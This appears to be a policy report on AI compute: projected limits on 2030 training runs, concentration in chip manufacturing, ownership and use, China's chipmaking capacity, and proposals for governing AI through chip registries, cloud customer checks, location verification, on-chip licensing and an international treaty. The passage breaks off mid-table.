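- Chips would do four times as much computation per watt.
- Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles efficiency again.
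- The run would last three times as long as Llama's 72 days, so less of the work would have to happen at once.

Together these reduce the power by a factor of 24, which leaves about 200 times Llama's requirement, or roughly 6 GW.

The analysis then estimated the largest run that each input would allow.

| Limit in 2030 | Largest training run |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1–5 GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
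| Power across several US sites (2–45 GW) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips (20–400 million H100e) | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

The last limit exists because training steps have to happen in order, so beyond some point adding chips doesn't make training faster. The power limits are probably looser than the table suggests, because Epoch AI's forecast of US data center power was too low.

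In Epoch AI's central case, 100 million H100e could complete a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At that ratio, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 22 million H100e. This is slightly more than all the chips sold before 2026, but only 2% to 6% of the totals projected for the end of 2030. At $3,300 each, the chips would cost about $73 billion. If chips make up 40% of a data center's cost, the whole cluster would cost about $180 billion.

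*AI in 2030* reaches a similar sum by extending past trends. It projects that the leading models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025, on clusters costing about $200 billion. With Grok 4 as the 2025 baseline, that would be 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, two and a half times the earlier figure. Developing a single model would cost only billions of dollars, since the cluster can do other work before and after.

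The assumed run length is a weak point in the 2024 calculation. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier training runs have settled at around two months, partly because developers don't want to finish a long run with outdated methods. If a run in 2030 lasted 72 days like Llama's, it would need about 17 GW instead of 6 GW, and correspondingly more chips.

A run that size may have to be spread over several sites. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100e and 1.1 GW of power, and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since become the largest site. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Five more doublings from 700,000 H100e would bring one site to 22 million in about three years, if the local grid could support it.

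### Final runs, experiments and inference

Only a small part of the world's compute goes into the final training runs that produce the leading models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, or about 11% of the 16 million then in operation. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year went to inference and half to research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments, such as testing methods on smaller models, and the rest went to final training runs.

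If that pattern held in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute and less than 3% of the world's. *AI in 2030* puts a single frontier run at about 2.5% of installed capacity while it is under way. The same share of the stock projected for the end of 2030 would be 10 million to 25 million H100e, enough for a run of about 1 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Developers could therefore come close to Epoch AI's projection without changing how they divide their compute, as long as spending grows.

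Developers could train larger models by concentrating computing power in a single training run. The 2024 analysis assumed that the best-equipped company might hold 33% of AI data center capacity and devote 80% of that to one training run, or 26% of the total. No company is near that now. The five developers in the Chip Users explorer (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) together used about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 38% of the operational stock. Much of the rest served other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media.

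This spare capacity has let the leading developers grow faster than the industry. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. To illustrate how long such growth could last, Epoch AI considers two hypothetical companies that start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world total triples. They would have about 80% within five years. If the total only doubled each year, which is closer to what the spending forecasts imply, they would reach that share in two. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's, and their largest training runs would have to grow more slowly or use a larger share of their compute.

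Training and inference will compete for the same chips. *AI in 2030* predicts that a model's lifetime inference will use about as much compute as its training, because better training makes each unit of inference more useful, and so makes the model worth running more. The boundary between the two is also becoming less clear. To train models to reason step by step, developers have a model attempt many problems and then train it on the successful attempts, so part of the training compute is used to run the model.

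H100e figures measure only peak arithmetic speed, so they probably understate how much inference the money will buy. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in the year when its compute grew 2.6-fold.

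## How concentrated are the making and owning of AI chips?

AI chip manufacturing and ownership are both concentrated in a few companies. One Dutch company builds the machines that print the most advanced circuits, one Taiwanese company manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips, and five American companies own about 70% of the world's AI compute. Use of that compute was less concentrated at the end of 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic are now taking a growing share of new capacity.

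### From machine to finished chip

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and according to Patel it sells them for about $400 million each. It depends on the German company Carl Zeiss for the mirrors. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export a machine, and the US government also has leverage because the machines contain American parts.

TSMC uses these machines to make chips that other companies have designed. It earned 73% of contract chipmakers' revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 69% at the end of 2024, according to Counterpoint Research. For the third quarter, Counterpoint puts TSMC at 75% and Samsung, in second place, at 6.4%. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is third.

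Those shares cover chips of every kind, including simple ones for cars and appliances. IDC (2026) expects TSMC to have 44% of the market in 2026 under a wider definition that also counts companies that manufacture their own designs. Neither figure is specific to AI chips, where TSMC's position is far stronger because Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on it.

TSMC also leads in advanced packaging. IDC reports that the target for CoWoS, TSMC's packaging process, is 125,000 wafers a month, about eight times its capacity in early 2024. Nvidia is also expanding its packaging capacity with the American company Amkor and the Taiwanese company SPIL.

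Three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron, an American company with large factories in Taiwan and Japan. Memory has become expensive even though three companies supply it. Patel says that memory makers have raised prices much faster than TSMC has and now keep more of the money from AI than TSMC does.

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), or about 65% of the 20 million sold by all companies. Google's TPUs, which Broadcom helps to design, added almost 4 million. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips equal about 0.9 million H100e, because each has about two thirds of an H100's speed.

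| Step | Suppliers | Main location | Government with direct authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML (100%) | Netherlands | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC (nearly all leading AI chips) | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with Amkor and SPIL | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea | South Korea; United States for Micron |
| Design, by compute sold through 2025 | Nvidia (65%), Google with Broadcom (20%), Amazon (5%), AMD, Huawei and others (10%) | United States; China for Huawei | United States; China for Huawei |

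US export rules cover most of this chain, more than the last column suggests, because they apply to many foreign products that depend on American software, equipment or designs. In practice, the United States still needs help from the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, whose officials oversee the factories.

The companies that control the chain don't always earn the most from it. The ten largest contract chipmakers had combined revenue of $53.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Nvidia, which owns no chip factories, had revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to July.

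### How Nvidia reserves supply

Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* also puts Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies at $390 billion, up from $279 billion three months earlier. The $111 billion increase is almost as large as Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. Most of the earlier total came from long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to Jeong Ju-ho's *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원* (2026). Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments, including those to customers, at $540 billion.

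Nvidia's agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates, shows how such a promise reserves capacity. Substrates are the layered boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of the server. Nvidia says that, under the agreement, Kinsus plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production should start in the second half of 2027, and the full increase should be ready by the third quarter of 2028. Kinsus can invest because it knows who will buy the output, and a competitor that wants substrates in 2028 will have to find them elsewhere.

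The commitments are large even compared with Nvidia's growth plans. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October, so its goods cost about 25 cents to produce per dollar of sales. At that ratio, $390 billion of supplies would support about $1.5 trillion of sales, or roughly two years at the annual rate of about $740 billion that its outlook implies for fiscal 2028. Higher memory prices would shorten that period.

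Competitors already seem to be short of supply. Epoch AI cites an industry analyst who says Google has had to buy large quantities of Nvidia's GPUs because it couldn't get enough TPUs. That is one person's claim, but it is consistent with the same few factories serving both companies. Nvidia takes on a risk in exchange for priority, since it will owe its suppliers the money even if demand for AI chips falls.

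### Who owns the chips

The five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An Epoch AI newsletter gives a slightly lower figure of about two thirds, up from about 60%. Both show ownership becoming more concentrated while total compute was growing very fast.

Google is the largest owner, with about 5 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of that to TPUs, with an interval of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. The other four hyperscalers have mostly bought from Nvidia.

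| Owner | Share of AI compute, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | 25% |
| Meta | 11% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | 35% |
| Chinese companies | just over 5% |
| All others | about 24% |

The last row includes specialized clouds such as CoreWeave, as well as SpaceX, whose AI division was formerly the separate company xAI.

Nvidia's sales are spread more widely than ownership of AI compute as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Microsoft accounted for 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue, Meta for 13%, Amazon and Google for 9% each, and Oracle for 7% to 8%. These shares are analysts' estimates that Epoch AI adjusted to fit Nvidia's statements about its largest customers. In the quarter to October 2026, the customers that Nvidia classes as Hyperscale accounted for 56% of its data center revenue, and smaller owners for the rest. The hyperscalers' share of all compute is higher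 because Google and Amazon have kept almost all their own chips.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts the company that controls compute as its owner, even if investors or a data center developer own part of it, as they will at Meta's planned Hyperion site. "China" refers to companies based there, wherever their chips are, and doesn't imply that the government owns the chips.

Chinese companies owned just over 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, less than OpenAI alone was using. This count excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the researchers Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024. Even if all were H100s, they would add only half a percentage point to China's share.

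### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they run on. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers with the most compute in December 2025. Shares are out of the roughly 16 million H100e then in operation.

| Developer | H100e used | 90% interval | Share | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
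| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | SpaceX |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first.

The OpenAI estimate is the better supported of the two for developers that rent chips. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to H100e by assuming that OpenAI's chips matched the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gave nearly the same result, 1.64 million H100e.

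The main evidence on Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo that OpenAI, its chief competitor, wrote for investors. The memo put Anthropic at 1.4 GW, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending was 42% of OpenAI's. This gap may exist because Anthropic added most of its compute late in the year, or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's chips. The sites that Amazon built for Anthropic support the 1.4 GW figure. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus alone held about 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic also rents Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

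The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab have wide intervals because their parent companies don't say what share of their chips the labs use. According to Epoch AI, Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. A company can therefore own far more compute than its AI lab uses.

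### Why developers rent

Developers rent mostly because data centers cost so much to build. Patel explains that a cloud company usually signs a contract with a customer before it builds, then uses that contract to borrow the money. The developer gets its compute without first raising tens of billions of dollars.

Meta and SpaceX have enough money of their own to build without a customer, so they can decide later whether to use the capacity or rent it out. Scarcity lets them charge high rents. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own. Patel says it has charged them $25 million to $40 million per megawatt a year, and puts the normal cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 site, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 (Epoch AI).

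In some cases even the user is hard to identify. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Anthropic pays for the compute and records all the revenue. When Microsoft did the same with OpenAI's models, it paid for the compute itself and gave OpenAI 20% of the revenue. Epoch AI counts the compute as Anthropic's in the first case but not as OpenAI's in the second. Including the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models would raise OpenAI's total by up to about a quarter, but OpenAI couldn't have moved that capacity to training because Microsoft controlled it.

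### Will two developers take most of the new compute?

Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be taking half of the world's new compute by the end of 2027. He told Dwarkesh that if the trend continues, the two companies will control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028.

Patel says OpenAI and Anthropic will add about 30% of the world's new capacity in 2026, which agrees with other evidence. The two companies together had about 3.3 GW at the start of the year, and Epoch AI cites forecasts that each will have 5 to 6 GW by the end of it. If both reach 6 GW, they will have added 8.7 GW, or 29% of the 30 GW that SemiAnalysis expects the whole world to add.

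Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take 40% to 50% of the 50 GW of new capacity in 2027, mostly under contracts they have already signed. That would bring their combined total to between 32 and 37 GW. OpenAI's plans looked more modest in May 2026, when Epoch AI reported an internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 GW, and Anthropic has the same, their combined total would be 24 GW. They would then have added only 12 GW in 2027, about a quarter of the new capacity. The two companies may have signed enough contracts since May to explain the difference.

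The results for 2028 depend on the share the two developers take of a further 70 GW:

| Path | Two developers' capacity, end of 2027 | Share of new capacity in 2028 | Capacity, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's May forecast, with Anthropic equal to it | 24 GW | 50% | 59 GW |
| Patel's forecast for 2027 | 32–37 GW | 50% | 67–72 GW |
| Patel's forecast for 2027 | 32–37 GW | 75% | 84–90 GW |

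On the first path, the two companies would have to grow their capacity about 2.5-fold in 2028 to take half. OpenAI has grown faster than that, tripling its capacity in both 2024 and 2025, but from a base of less than 1 GW.

Even if they took half of the new compute in 2028, they would not control most of the total. Patel agrees that the world could have more than 200 GW by then. On his path, half of the additions would give the two about a third of that capacity. Their share of computing power would be higher, roughly 40%, because their chips would be newer than average. This assumes that computation per watt improves by about a third a year. To pass half of the world's computing power, they would need to take around three quarters of the additions in 2028.

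The podcast also discusses a combined total of 100 GW, which Patel calls a very aggressive goal. He suggests that reaching it would take 70% to 80% of new compute in 2028. Reaching it from his own 2027 figures would take more than 90%.

Money is a harder limit. At $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, 70 GW would cost $700 billion to $1.05 trillion a year. If compute continues to take about two thirds of a developer's revenue, the two developers would need combined revenue of $1.05 trillion to $1.6 trillion a year, compared with $100 billion in July 2026. Their revenue would have to grow by a factor of about 2.6 to 3.1 every year. Anthropic has recently grown faster than that, but no company has grown that fast at this scale.

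Prices would probably also rise. According to Patel, almost anyone can make money at today's prices by running a free Chinese model on rented chips, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have to outbid many other users. He thinks they might have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to take 70% of new supply. They could afford that only if their models earned far more than everyone else's. Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt of the compute it uses to serve customers, but this could fall if regulators or safety concerns kept the best models off the market. Patel's example was OpenAI's decision to hold back its Astra model, which it has since released.

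Google, Meta and Amazon could also refuse to sell, because they have their own uses for the chips. The two developers' share of new compute in 2028 seems more likely to be between a third and a half than three quarters. Even that would be a large increase from the 15% to 20% of operating compute that Epoch AI estimates they had at the end of 2025.

### Custom chips and competing factories

Custom chips weaken Nvidia's position but not TSMC's. If Google and Amazon replaced every Nvidia chip with their own, they would still depend on TSMC's factories and the same three memory makers.

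The world added an average of about 6.5 million H100e of compute a quarter in the year to September 2026, and probably 8 million to 10 million in the last of those quarters. TPUs made up 2 million H100e of that last quarter's total, or about 20% to 25%, close to their 20% share of all compute sold through 2025. Sales of custom chips and Nvidia chips are both growing quickly, and the figures don't yet show a clear shift from one to the other.

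Ownership of custom chips is changing faster. Epoch AI has so far attributed every TPU to Google, but Anthropic and other outside customers have begun to buy them. Patel says OpenAI is also building capacity with its own chips. Both changes reduce the hyperscalers' share of ownership and give more control to developers that already use a great deal of compute.

TSMC has competitors in advanced fabrication. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had products made with 2-nanometer processes, the newest generation, on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did. But these were a laptop processor and a phone processor, which are much smaller than AI chips and so easier to make without defects. Samsung has gained little from its early start. Its share of contract chipmaking fell from 6.9% to 6.4% in the third quarter, and Counterpoint Research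 says Samsung still needs to raise its yield, the proportion of chips that work, to win more advanced orders.

ASML's position looks the most secure. High prices for compute give other companies a strong incentive to enter the market, but so far the existing suppliers have just expanded slowly. According to Patel, Zeiss didn't expect at the start of 2026 to need to make enough mirrors for 100 EUV machines a year, but it now plans to do so by the end of the decade.

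### How much China can make

China is the only country trying to build the whole supply chain for itself. In 2022 it accounted for 30% to 35% of the AI compute being added worldwide, and the United States for 45% to 50%. Patel now puts China below 10% and the United States at about 70%, measured by power. He attributes the change partly to export controls and partly to American investors' greater willingness to take risks.

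Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the largest source of AI compute in China, at least by rated speed (Epoch AI). But Huawei has also used foreign parts in its chips. Patel says that in 2026 China still relies mostly on smuggled chips, chips TSMC made for customers it didn't know were linked to Huawei, and HBM from Samsung.

Fabrication and memory both limit China's output of AI chips. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it prints fine circuits with older equipment, which takes more steps and ruins more chips. CXMT, China's main maker of DRAM, is only starting to produce the stacked kind that AI chips need. Patel expects both companies' new factories to make a large difference in 2028, when China could add 5 to 10 GW of domestically made chips. That would be 7% to 14% of world additions, measured by power. China's share of added computing power would be smaller, because Patel treats 50 GW of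 Chinese chips as equal to about 20 GW of American ones.

Patel's outlook for 2029 is much higher and harder to accept. He calls it "completely reasonable" that China could add 50 GW that year, some of it with foreign chips. But he expects the whole world to add only 90 to 100 GW, so the rest of the world would have to add less than in 2028. Unless China imported most of the chips, its own production would also have to rise several-fold in a year. China's heavy subsidies, which Patel believes exceed those of all other countries combined, make rapid growth likely, but money can't quickly replace machines that nobody in China yet makes in volume. Growth will also depend on whether other countries keep selling China their older chipmaking equipment.

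Chinese developers have produced competitive models with much less compute. Patel estimates that the leading Chinese labs other than ByteDance each have 100 to 200 megawatts at most, whereas Anthropic will have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. A country's share of the world's chips is therefore an imperfect guide to how good its models are.

### Where the data centers go

The location of a data center determines which government can inspect it, tax it or cut off its power. Many governments want that influence, along with the investment. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have offered American AI companies land, energy and money, and the European Union has promised to support very large AI data centers.

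This competition has not yet moved much capacity to countries other than the United States and China. If the United States is adding 70% of new compute and China less than 10%, other countries are adding a little over 20%, compared with 15% to 25% in 2022. The increase in the American share came almost entirely from China's.

Opposition within the United States may push more data centers abroad than foreign governments' offers have. Patel mentions restrictions in New York and Texas, and a proposal in Ohio to make developers pay their neighbors' property taxes. If projects move abroad, the same American companies would still own most of the chips but would need permits and electricity from another government.

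## How could control over chips be used to govern AI?

Governments could use control over chips to see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets to build it, and stop people who break the rules. As of 2026, monitoring methods are the most mature. Outsiders can already find the largest data centers, and cloud companies know who rents their chips and for how long. Most methods for stopping a chip remotely are still at the research stage.

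### Why chips rather than data, algorithms or people

The case for using chips rests on four properties that Sastry and colleagues identify. Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building with a large power supply. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, because chips have known speeds and their owners can count them. Finally, very few companies make the chips. The researchers rated compute and three alternatives on each property.

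| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Supplied by few | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

These ratings are judgments, and the one for excludability is the most convincing. A chip can do only so much work at once, so one person's use leaves less for everyone else, whereas any number of people can use copies of the same file. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. A company can also remove hackers from its chips once it notices them, but it can't take back an algorithm they have copied.

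People without access to company records find compute harder to quantify than the table suggests, as Epoch AI's overestimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips showed. A regulator that could demand those records would have less trouble.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research. But skill is hard to measure, and rights to privacy and free association limit how far a government may direct where people work.

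Regulators could also control only how people use finished models, but Sastry and colleagues doubt that this would be enough to prevent the worst harms. One copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, and thieves can copy even unreleased models. Training is easier to find because it takes so much compute at once.

That argument applies only to models that need a lot of compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Rules about large clusters would miss both.

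### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues call the three purposes visibility, allocation and enforcement. The purposes overlap, since a government that withholds chips from a company as punishment is both allocating compute and enforcing a rule.

Governments already commonly influence who gets computing power. They pay for supercomputers that universities can use, and the United States restricts chip sales to China. A more ambitious idea is a compute reserve that works a little like a central bank. A government, or several together, would buy most of the leading chips at market prices and release them at a pace it thought safe. For example, it might fill half of each order at once and the rest six months later. Societies have rarely trusted governments with such power over the pace of a whole technical field, and Sastry and colleagues leave open whether they should.

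A reserve or a production limit would also raise the price of compute, which would hurt universities and small companies most. The usual proposal for limiting this harm is to control only chips made for AI data centers, which in 2022 made up less than 1% of advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. This would spare people who buy phones and gaming computers, but startups that rent AI chips would still face higher prices.

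### A registry of chip sales

A registry would record each AI chip when it leaves the factory and every time it changes hands. This approach relies on there being few companies to track, since TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips and a few companies design them. A regulator would know how many chips each owner has and could ask about any that went missing. Secret production would be difficult, because almost nobody can build a factory that makes competitive chips.

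The registry would not show what anyone was doing with the chips, and it would miss the chips already sold. New sales would soon outweigh these if compute keeps growing fast, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unregistered chips, whatever their share of the total. The 42 million or so H100e that the world had in September 2026 are roughly twice what a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need. Scher and colleagues would therefore require governments to find the existing chips too.

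The technology for tracking chips is simple enough, except that each chip needs a cheap mark that a thief can't remove. The records are still scattered, so CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a Georgetown University research center, recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each exported chip should be, even after several resales.

### Customer checks by cloud companies

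*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies take roughly the same steps with AI customers that banks take to prevent money laundering. They would verify customers' identities, keep records of large computing jobs, and refuse service to customers who break the rules. Ownership is the chokepoint because five companies own about 70% of the world's AI compute and most leading developers rent at least part of what they use.

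Cloud companies already have much of the information regulators would need. They bill by the hour for each chip, so they know how much compute a customer has used. They can probably also tell training from inference, because a cluster that serves the public constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored nearby. But cloud companies can't see what data a model was trained on, or whether its developer ran a particular safety test, unless the customer gives them access to its code and data.

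Training is harder to recognize when it includes running the model on practice problems, which looks like inference but involves no outside users. A developer's own experiments look similar. Low internet traffic therefore shows that a cluster isn't serving the public, but not that it is training a new model.

Customer checks work best when the cloud company and the developer are separate. Google and Meta run their own AI labs on their own chips, so they would be reporting on themselves. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal use, but this would achieve little without outside audits. Checks by a single cloud company also miss any computing power a developer rents elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, rents from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, and only a regulator that combined their records could see how much it rents in total.

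In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 called for identity checks on foreign customers and for reports when those customers trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the technical means of checking customers are more developed than the legal ones.

Cloud customers object that checks would reveal their secrets to their providers or the government. This objection is fairly weak for personal privacy, because the checks can rely on billing data and cover only the largest customers. In early 2024, renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $100 million, far more than individuals or university labs could pay.

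The reply is weaker when the concern is trade secrets. A regulator's files would show how much compute each developer puts into each model, which most developers now keep secret. Spies and competitors would want those files, and staff who left the regulator for a competitor would take some of the knowledge with them. Sastry and colleagues suggest collecting as little information as possible and limiting who can see it. In the long run, they hope cryptographic methods will let a developer prove it followed a rule without revealing anything else.

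### Checking where chips are

Registries and customer records depend on people telling the truth. Location verification would test whether an exported chip is where its buyer said it would be. It would rely on the chip's designer, usually Nvidia, to supply the software.

GPS isn't suitable because its signals are easy to fake and often can't get through the walls of a data center, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The leading alternative measures delay. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a signal to the chip. The chip sends back a reply that proves its identity, and the landmark times the round trip. Since no signal travels faster than light, the longest possible distance is

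distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore. Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a 5-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 750 kilometers away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence of a chip's location. A slow reply is ambiguous because it could come from a chip in China or from one on a busy network in Malaysia. CSET therefore expects the system to produce leads for investigators, who would then visit the site. CSET concludes that the method would help enforcement but has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

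Estimates of the cost of location verification differ. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial".

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking chips in real time can't work at scale, partly because they sit inside servers in complicated networks. There is reasonable evidence against this. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports a demonstration of the delay method on Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia says its GPUs can already gather the necessary data, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But a demonstration doesn't show how well the method would resist skilled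 smugglers.

The chip industry's position on tracking is less clear. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a proposed US law "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

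In March 2026, a House committee passed a version of the proposed Chip Security Act, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The bill would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could accept on-site audits instead of signals from the chip, which would suit data centers with no internet connection.

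Rehman objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, when surprise visits are needed to stop owners from moving chips before inspectors arrive. Under that wording, the department could require surprise visits but wouldn't have to.

Congress has been considering the act as part of the annual defense bill. The text released on December 8 would further restrict China's access to AI chips, and the House could vote on the bill within days (Shepardson and Freifeld 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

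Nvidia's public slogan on such laws is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill forbids these features. But the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as *requiring* a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside an approved area, which would not stop a company from adding one.

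### Controls built into the chip

Location verification only provides information, but other hardware-enabled mechanisms could stop a chip from working. Sastry and colleagues describe a chip that needs a digital license, which a regulator would renew from time to time. If the license expired, the chip would slow down or shut off.

Another design would limit how fast a chip exchanges data with chips outside an approved group. The chip's owner could use the group normally but couldn't link thousands of chips into a cluster to train a leading model. Either feature would have to come from the chip's designer.

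Drawing on a 2024 study, Scher and colleagues expect these features to need two to five years of development before they could resist secret tampering by a capable government. As of November 2025, the researchers knew of no significant progress. Less secure versions might take only months to develop. Upgrading existing chips could then take another one to two years, if regulators already knew where the chips were.

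The most serious objection is that this power could be abused. Whoever renews the licenses could shut down a rival's data centers, and so could a hacker. Sastry and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve the largest training runs, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorized person to unlock them. This would make it harder for anyone to act alone, but each party could also block harmless work or demand something in return for its approval.

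Sharing control would also reduce other countries' dependence on the United States. Without it, a foreign buyer would probably rely on Washington to keep its chips running, because American export rules cover most of the supply chain. A government that distrusted Washington would then have more reason to buy from Huawei or support its own chipmakers, which would weaken the control over time. But sharing control would require the United States to give up some of its influence, and it might do so only if other countries accepted limits too.

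### Finding large sites and inspecting them

Large data centers need land, cooling and a great deal of power, so a government can look for them without their owners' help. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers in the world could draw more than 100 megawatts in 2023. Epoch AI already finds data centers this way for its public tracker, and intelligence agencies can also use better satellites and intercepted communications. A country could hide a site underground or inside another industrial plant, but this would cost considerably more.

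Satellites can't see what the chips are doing, so a government that needs to know would have to send inspectors. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows how strict such a system could be. The institute believes that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with current methods, so its treaty would halt progress toward such systems, possibly for decades. These are its main limits:

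| What the treaty covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| Training that needs no approval | Below 10²² FLOP |
| Training that needs approval and monitoring | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Banned training | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training of existing models | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Largest cluster allowed outside declared sites | 16 H100e |
| First register of larger clusters | Within 120 days, then updated every 90 days |
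| Notice before moving chips | 14 days |

The ban would set the limit on training compute far below current practice. Training Grok 4 took 500 times the limit, and 50 to 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, though people could keep using them. The cluster limit would affect few hobbyists, because sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size would need two years to reach the banned level, assuming it ran at half its top speed. The same assumption can be used to estimate how quickly larger hidden clusters could reach that level.

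| Hidden cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard it is to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 28 hours | Probably easy |
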